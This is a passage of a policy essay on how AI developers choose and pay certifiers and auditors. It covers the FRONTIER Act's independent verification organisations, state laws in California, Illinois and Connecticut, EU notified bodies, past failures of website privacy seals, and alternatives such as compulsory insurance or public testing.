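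xAI's half-signature is harder to explain by legal convenience alone. It accepted the chapter that might have delayed its most powerful models and rejected the ones that concerned its training data. One explanation is that copyright rules threatened its business more. The safety chapter also leaves developers a good deal of discretion over how much risk is acceptable, so xAI may have expected it to change little. Whatever the reason, developers that can pick individual chapters will tend to leave out the ones that cost them most.

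The Commission could not fine model developers under the Act until August 2026, so for the first year a signatory that broke its promises risked little beyond embarrassment. The signatures therefore show which rules companies were willing to accept in public, but they are weak evidence of how closely those companies followed the code. Daske and colleagues' work on accounting suggests that some companies adopt a demanding standard in name only.

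### Certificates for sale

Companies that buy AI products often want a document showing that somebody has checked the supplier. Suppliers commonly offer a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023. The standard covers how a company manages AI, including who is responsible for risks, how the company assesses them and whether it keeps records. Anthropic obtained a certificate in January 2025 from Schellman, an American audit firm.

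The certificate does not show whether a particular model is safe. A developer could identify a danger, record it, have the right manager accept it, and release the model without breaching the standard. As with accounting standards, every company follows the same published text but chooses and pays its own auditor. National accreditation bodies supervise many of these auditors, partly by watching them work, a method with the same weakness as accompanied hospital inspections.

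AIUC-1 is a newer standard for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks such as answering customers' complaints or changing their bookings. The start-up behind it, the AI Underwriting Company, also arranges insurance for agents that meet the standard. Certification includes repeated technical tests, for example attempts to make the agent leak private data, so it examines the product more directly than ISO/IEC 42001 does. Brundage and colleagues, two of whom work for the company, note that insurers could offer better terms to businesses that choose audited models. Having to pay claims gives an insurer a reason to care whether the tests are good, but also a reason to ignore any harm that the policy excludes.

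When checks are light, certified sites can be less trustworthy than uncertified ones, as happened with an older seal for websites. In the 2000s many websites displayed a privacy seal from TRUSTe, then the best-known certifier of its kind. Edelman (2011), in *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications and Search Results*, compared certified sites with others, using automated tests for problems such as spam and harmful downloads. About 5.4% of the TRUSTe sites were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of the other sites. The difference persisted among complex commercial sites, where one might expect more problems.

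Edelman argues that dubious sites had the most to gain from looking respectable, and that TRUSTe's checks were too weak to keep them out. Unlike the weak applicants in Lerner and Tirole's model, dubious websites could choose an easy certifier, because visitors did not know which certifiers were tough. The tests measured spam and malicious software, which is not quite what a privacy seal promises to prevent, so the result is better evidence of which sites sought the seal than of how well they kept their privacy promises.

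TRUSTe also did less checking than it advertised. The US Federal Trade Commission announced in 2014 that the company had skipped its promised yearly review more than 1,000 times between 2006 and 2013. TRUSTe agreed to pay $200,000. Its customers had little reason to complain, since they kept their seals without a review.

A more recent dispute concerns SOC 2 reports, in which an auditor gives an opinion on how a company protects its customers' data. Software start-ups often need one before a large customer will sign a contract. In March 2026 TechCrunch reported that an anonymous critic had accused Delve, a start-up that automates compliance work, of generating auditors' conclusions in advance for audit firms that then approved them with little checking. Delve denied this, saying that it supplied templates, that independent auditors wrote the final opinions, and that customers could choose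 their own auditor. An anonymous accusation against one company is weak evidence, but a start-up that needs a report quickly to close a sale does have an incentive to choose a faster auditor.

### Whether customers tell certifiers apart

Edelman's comparison of two website seals, TRUSTe and BBBOnLine, shows that a certifier can gain little from being stricter, though optimists expect customers to recognise and reward strictness. BBBOnLine, run by the Better Business Bureau, was the stricter seal, and sites that carried it were slightly more trustworthy than average. Both seals were available at the same time to the same kind of websites, yet TRUSTe had far more clients.

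Customers may do better when a certifier has had decades to build a reputation. Brundage and colleagues cite Underwriters Laboratories, which has tested electrical goods in the United States since the 1890s, as evidence that companies will voluntarily pay for certification if buyers avoid products without it. But people would discover careless testing much sooner with a faulty toaster than with an AI model that has a rare, dangerous flaw.

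Large corporate customers have the expertise to ask who did the testing, how long it took and what the tester could see, but their purchasing departments often ask only whether the supplier has the certificate. When that is all they ask, a supplier gains nothing by paying more for a stricter auditor. The premium that optimists rely on is still a guess, because no one seems to have published a measurement of how much more customers will pay for an AI product from a developer with a stricter certifier.

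The assurance levels that Brundage and colleagues propose would let buyers compare audits, since buyers could require a second-level audit as easily as a certificate. But auditors would have a commercial reason to describe a shallow audit as a deep one, so someone other than the auditor and its client would have to confirm the level.

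## Who picks, pays and re-checks certifiers under AI laws and bills

So far, developers and evaluators have mostly agreed on the terms of access, payment and publication between themselves. New laws will take some of those decisions away from them, but by early December 2026 none of the American schemes had begun producing audits.

The federal FRONTIER Act is still a bill. Three Republicans and three Democrats introduced it as H.R. 9925 on July 23, 2026, and it then went to two House committees (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). The same month, Illinois became the first state to require frontier developers to hire an independent auditor (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). These audits start in January 2028 (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026).

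Connecticut enacted its law in May 2026 (Hunton, *Connecticut Signs Comprehensive AI Bill Into Law*, 2026), and its pilot begins in July 2027, according to the AI auditing company BABL AI (2026). Virginia has only ordered a study of the IVO model, with a report due November 1, 2026.

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 on September 9, 2026, together with AB 1405, a law on AI auditors, as Fox-Sowell reports in *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). SB 813's proposed liability shield for developers failed, but legislators rewrote the bill. Some commentary is therefore out of date, including the Institute for Law & AI's description of SB 813 as a failed bill.

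| | FRONTIER Act (IVOs) | California | Connecticut pilot | Illinois | EU AI Act (notified bodies) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory? | Yes, for the largest developers | No | No | Yes, for large developers | Yes, for some high-risk systems |
| Who selects | Developer | Developer | Probably the company | Developer | Usually the system's provider |
| Who pays | Left open, probably the developer | Developer, at market rates | Probably the company | Developer | Provider |
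| Minimum standard | Federal rules; benefits must outweigh catastrophic risk | No new safety standard | State AI and privacy laws | Developer's own framework and the Act's requirements | The Act's requirements |
| Legal benefit | Avoids fines; no protection in lawsuits | Courts can consider the audit | Some help in court | Avoids fines | Access to the EU market |
| Re-checking | Officials can order a repeat | None required | None known | None known | National authorities can check systems on sale |
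| Limits on switching | None | None | None known | None known | No parallel applications; certifiers share refusals |
| Publication | Summary and redacted report | Not required | Evaluation of the pilot | Summary and redacted report | Certificate goes in an EU database, partly public |
| What a certifier loses if it errs | Licence, but rarely money | Designation or registration | Not known | Not known | Authorisation, and possibly damages |

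### Private checks under the FRONTIER Act

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, requires two kinds of private check. A developer that has earned more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years must hire an auditor every year to check whether it follows its own published safety framework. If it has earned more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion, it must also retain a licensed IVO, which judges whether the framework and safeguards are good enough.

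Both duties apply only to companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Officials may raise that threshold but not lower it, so a company that learned to build an equally dangerous model with less computing could avoid both.

A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would license the IVOs. Each applicant would have to submit a plan describing its tests and methods. Before granting a license, the Under Secretary would have to find every part of the plan adequate and the applicant independent of the AI industry. As in Hadfield and Clark's proposal, IVOs could use different methods as long as they met the government's minimum requirements.

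The test in the bill is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, which the bill defines as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage to property. Suppose a model's expected benefits are $50 billion, and misuse could do $1 trillion of damage. An IVO that puts the chance of that misuse at 1% would estimate the expected harm at $10 billion and approve the safeguards, while one that puts it at 10% would estimate $100 billion and reject them. Both estimates could be honest, but the developer would prefer the first IVO. Federal rules could narrow this disagreement by prescribing how to estimate the risk, though no one knows how to do so reliably.

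An IVO must report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, at least every six months. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy. The developer cannot hide a bad report from officials, which removes the easiest kind of certifier shopping. But the IVO decides whether to report more often, so a developer could still favour one that rarely does. The bill also does not stop an IVO from discussing its findings with the developer before filing them.

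An unfavourable report would not by itself block a release. The developer must describe how it will respond, and the IVO gives an opinion on whether that response is enough. If the IVO finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must alert the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary can suspend the model. A favourable report gives the developer no protection in court, unlike Ball's safe harbour. The developer therefore has less to gain from a lenient IVO than under Ball's scheme, but still has reason to avoid one that might get its model suspended.

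### Fees, switching and repeat assessments

The annual auditor's pay must not depend on the result of the audit. The bill has no such rule for IVOs, although their judgements are broader and matter more. Instead, the Under Secretary must issue regulations on their conflicts of interest and funding within 180 days of enactment, and these could extend the ban to IVOs. Even then, a flat fee would not make an IVO independent, because its contract for the next year might still depend on its findings.

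The bill also does not limit switching. Suppose an IVO reports in March that a developer's safeguards are inadequate, and the developer replaces it in April. The new IVO would not have to consult the old one, whereas a bank's new supervisor often must consult the previous supervisor. The Under Secretary would still have the March report and could ask why the developer had switched. A switch made before the first IVO had filed anything would be harder to detect, because the bill does not require a dismissed IVO to submit its unfinished findings. The Under Secretary could probably require this by regulation, since the bill allows any rule reasonably necessary to run the licensing system.

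Officials could order an extra assessment at any time to reproduce an IVO's findings, to check that the developer made the recommended corrections, or to follow up an incident. This is the bill's best protection against lenient IVOs. However, an IVO would also carry out the extra assessment, and the bill doesn't require it to be a different one. One clause lets the Under Secretary order "a licensed IVO" to prepare a report, which probably means officials could choose a rival. The bill sets no minimum number of repeat assessments, and such programmes can shrink over time, as Medicare's re-checks of hospitals did.

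### What an IVO would lose by being wrong

The Under Secretary must revoke an IVO's licence after finding that models the IVO verified fall short of the required level of safety. The IVO can keep its licence by showing that it reported the problem and recommended an adequate correction, but the developer ignored it. This rewards IVOs for reporting problems openly, but may also lead them to protect themselves by filling their reports with minor recommendations.

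The threat of losing its licence deters an IVO more when it has more clients. Suppose it has *n* equally valuable clients, and one will leave unless the IVO overlooks a fault. If the IVO refuses, it keeps *n* − 1 clients. If it agrees, it keeps all *n* unless officials discover the fault and revoke its licence, which happens with probability *p*, so on average it keeps *n*(1 − *p*). Refusing is more profitable only if *p* is greater than 1/*n*, which is 10% for an IVO with ten clients and 50% for one with two. Only the very largest developers would need an IVO, so most IVOs would have few clients, and officials would have to re-check them often for the threat to work.

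Lawsuits would add little to that threat. A licensed IVO would be immune from claims for losses caused by a catastrophic risk in a model it assessed. Victims could sue only over death or serious physical injury, and they would have to prove with clear and convincing evidence that the IVO's wilful misconduct caused it. If a cyberattack did $5 billion of damage but injured nobody, its victims could not sue the IVO even if it had knowingly lied about the model. The bill forbids such lies but sets fines only for developers, so the IVO would mainly risk losing its licence. General laws against deceiving the government might also apply.

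Some immunity may be justified, because a testing company with $50 million in assets could not pay for a $5 billion accident, and the fear of such a claim might keep good evaluators out of the market. But the immunity would also protect a careless IVO from a $20 million claim that it could pay. In Franzoni's model, certifiers stop checking when the expected penalty is lower than the cost of a check. A cap on damages, perhaps at several times the IVO's annual fees, would keep some of the deterrent without bankrupting every IVO that made a mistake.

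Some business groups have asked for auditors to be more accountable than the FRONTIER Act would make IVOs. In 2025 the California Chamber of Commerce and three technology trade associations opposed an earlier version of AB 1405. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) quotes their letter, in which they asked that AI auditors face "reputational and legal consequences" for misconduct and negligence. These groups had an interest in defeating the bill, but they were right that calling an auditor "independent" means little if it faces no consequences for bad work.

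The FRONTIER Act would also stop states from imposing audit duties on AI developers for catastrophic risks. That would probably end Illinois's mandatory audits but leave California's and Connecticut's voluntary schemes in place. States could then no longer attract developers by requiring weaker audits, but they also couldn't require stricter ones if federal supervision failed. The Government Accountability Office would report every year on the number of IVOs, their capacity and their independence, which would give Congress some evidence of whether the market was working.

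### California's voluntary scheme

The first AI version of SB 813 would have given developers a full defence against claims of injury or property damage if a licensed certifier had approved the model. A later version weakened this to a presumption of reasonable care. The enacted text, in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), makes an audit that follows a recognised standard "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm from AI. A judge or jury can consider who did the audit and how thorough it was, so a strict IVO's audit could help a developer more in court than a lenient one's. However, the weaker legal protection also gives developers less reason to take part.

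The Government Operations Agency has until January 2028 to publish its criteria for IVOs. A developer may pay an IVO at market rates, as long as the payment does not depend on the result. The IVO must be free of the developer's control and report each year on its methods and any relevant changes in its funding. The law does not require anyone to repeat an IVO's tests or publish the results, and it does not limit switching between IVOs.

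A draft from June 2026 would have created a seven-member commission to write two sets of standards, one for legal compliance and a more demanding one for safety. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that no seven people could know enough about every use of AI. The enacted law drops the commission and requires the agency to consider existing standards and consult working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The engineers know the technology, but their employers stand to gain from standards they already meet.

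AB 1405 regulates auditors who check whether companies have the controls needed to comply with California's AI laws. From January 2029, auditors must register with the state before selling such audits, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). Registered auditors may not check their own work or have interests that would impair their independence, and they must disclose anything within the audit's scope that they could not examine. But the report goes to the company that paid for it, so this law does not ensure that officials or the public will see an unfavorable report.

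An earlier draft would have barred auditors from working for a client for a year after auditing it. The final law only forbids individual auditors from seeking or accepting a job with the client while taking part in the audit. Unless the agency adds a stricter rule, an auditor could write a generous report and apply for a job with the client days later. Licensed accountants can follow their own profession's independence rules instead.

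Members of the public can report misconduct, and auditors may not punish employees who do so. Such reports could expose invented results, because a whistleblower might know that a test never took place. They are less likely to expose an auditor that honestly runs a weak test. The state can remove offenders from the register, but must first let them correct or contest the problem.

### Illinois and Connecticut

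The Illinois law applies to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection says the auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied, explains any material departures and assesses its internal controls. The auditor therefore has less discretion than an IVO would have under the FRONTIER Act. If a developer promised to test every model for help with biological weapons, the auditor can ask for the test records. But the developer chose the test, and a company that promised little can easily pass a strict audit.

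According to the technology vendor Carahsoft, the auditor may not have a financial interest in the developer, and a summary and redacted report must be public within 30 days. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The larger fine is 0.6% of the smallest covered developer's annual revenue, so developers may worry more about publicity than about fines.

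Connecticut's pilot is closer to a market in certificates. The state's consumer protection department may approve up to five organisations to verify compliance with state laws on AI and data privacy (Connecticut General Assembly, 2026). Fathom says the framework is voluntary and the state sets the safety standards. The certificates would help companies in court but not fully protect them.

A policy institute must evaluate the pilot and make recommendations, which could provide some of the evidence still missing for AI. If it only counts certificates or asks companies whether they were satisfied, it will learn little about how strict the verifiers are, because a lenient verifier would do well on both measures. It could instead record which verifiers each company considered and have a second verifier repeat a random sample of tests. Even then, the companies that volunteer may be unusually careful,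 so their results would be a poor guide to what careless companies would do.

### Notified bodies under the EU AI Act

Europe's AI Act gives private certifiers a limited role. The providers of most high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, assess their own compliance. Private certifiers, called notified bodies, mainly check some biometric systems, such as facial recognition, and AI in products that already need outside certification, such as many medical devices. The rules for high-risk systems were due to start applying in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing many of them to December 2027.

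The limits on shopping around resemble those for medical devices. A provider can usually choose any suitable notified body, but it may not submit the same application to two at once, and notified bodies must tell each other about certificates they have refused, suspended or withdrawn. The provider has no choice when police or immigration authorities will use a biometric system, because a public authority certifies it.

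The EU's notified bodies must carry liability insurance unless their government accepts the liability. The EU therefore expects certifiers to pay for at least some of their mistakes, whereas the FRONTIER Act would protect certifiers from most claims for catastrophic harm. An insurer that expects claims may also examine the certifier's methods, though it will base the premium only on the compensation that victims are likely to recover.

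Developers of general-purpose models, including the most powerful ones, do not need a certificate from a notified body. The Commission supervises them directly and can appoint independent experts to evaluate their models.

### The objection to developers hiring their own referees

The Institute for Law & AI objects to the client-pays model in both voluntary and compulsory schemes, but the conflict of interest differs. Developers who find a certifier too strict may switch to another under either scheme, but only a voluntary scheme lets them leave altogether. An agreed minimum standard therefore offers more protection when certification is compulsory.

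Defenders argue that private certifiers have more expertise than officials and can change their tests faster. They can also point out that under the FRONTIER Act, developers would hire the IVOs, but the government would license them and see their reports, and it could order repeat assessments or ban an IVO permanently.

This reply is persuasive where officials can recognise a bad decision. They can check whether an IVO ran the tests in its plan, and a second team can repeat those tests. But they would struggle to tell whether a 1% estimate of a rare disaster should have been 10%, and on questions like that the developer's preference could influence the IVO without any dishonesty. The government may lack expertise, as defenders say, but that also makes it harder for officials to supervise the private experts.

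### Compulsory insurance

The Institute for Law & AI proposes requiring developers to buy liability insurance, so that whoever assesses the risk has money at stake. The developer would still choose and pay the insurer, but the insurer might have to pay for damage from a danger it overlooked. Insurers could charge careless developers more, insist on particular safeguards or refuse to cover a model. They would probably still need evaluators, but could hire them directly, much as investors hired the auditors in Mayhew and Pike's experiment.

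Pricing is the main difficulty. Suppose the law requires cover of $1 billion, and one insurer puts the chance of a full claim at 1% a year. It must charge $10 million a year to break even before its other costs. A rival that puts the chance at 0.1% needs to charge only $1 million, so it wins the business. Competition would therefore favour the most optimistic insurer. If the true chance is 1%, the rival has a 90% chance of going ten years without a claim, so its mistake would probably go unnoticed for that long.

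Insurers price car insurance using millions of past claims, but AI has not yet caused a catastrophe they could learn from. They can still study near misses and test results. Uncertainty about the risk might lead them to charge too much or refuse cover, which would keep out small developers that could not set aside $1 billion of their own.

The policy limit also weakens an insurer's incentive to require safety checks. In the earlier example, a $50 million check prevents $100 million in expected damage by making a $10 billion accident one percentage point less likely. An insurer that would pay at most $1 billion saves only $10 million, so it would not insist on the check. A higher limit would help only if insurers had enough capital to pay, and a flaw in one widely used model could produce claims against many policies at once.

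Nuclear insurance offers a possible solution. American nuclear operators must buy about $500 million of liability cover for each site from a single pool of insurers, so they cannot shop for a more optimistic insurer. If an accident costs more than that, all the operators contribute, up to a total of about $16 billion, which gives each a financial reason to care about the others' safety. But AI would have far fewer companies to share the cost, and competing developers might be reluctant to show each other their safety problems. Victims or taxpayers would still bear the cost of any damage above the limit.

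### Assigned auditors, pooled fees and public testing

Random assignment was part of the Gujarat reform that made pollution auditors more honest. Congress could amend the FRONTIER Act to have the Under Secretary assign an IVO to each developer. The IVO would then have less reason to please the developer and more reason to please the Under Secretary, who might favour an ally or avoid an IVO whose findings embarrassed the government. Assigning IVOs by lottery would limit such favouritism, but it could match a developer with an IVO that knows little about its kind of model. The bill lets IVOs subcontract parts of an assessment to specialists, which would reduce this problem.

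A smaller change would let developers choose their regular IVO but not the one that repeats its tests. The regular IVO could learn the developer's systems over several years and would still compete for clients by improving its methods. It would also know that a rival picked by neither it nor the developer might repeat its tests. IVOs might be lenient with each other if they expected to re-check each other's work, so a public laboratory would have to do some of the repeats.

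Anthropic's framework suggests public or pooled funding, so that evaluators do not depend on any single developer. But pooling achieves little if developers' choices still determine which evaluators get paid. Suppose five developers each pay $20 million into a fund, and the fund pays $20 million to whichever evaluator each developer selects. An evaluator that loses a client still loses $20 million. To avoid this, the fund would have to guarantee the evaluator's income for several years or let somebody else make the selection. A guaranteed income frees evaluators from pressure by developers, but it also makes it easier for a poor evaluator to stay in business.

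Under public testing, a government laboratory would examine the models itself. In June 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed regulating AI the way the US regulates aviation, with a regulator that could block unsafe releases. Under his proposal, qualified third parties would still test for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. A public laboratory could do this testing without depending on developers for business, and it could see classified information about attackers that private evaluators cannot.

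However, a public laboratory's funding could depend on politicians who want their country's AI companies to succeed, or who use those companies' models in government. State bank examiners were more lenient when local unemployment was high, which shows that public inspectors can respond to pressures other than fees. Developers could also hire the laboratory's best staff by paying them several times as much. And if the laboratory had sole authority and relied on a bad test, every developer would have to pass it, and no rival certifier could show that a better one existed.
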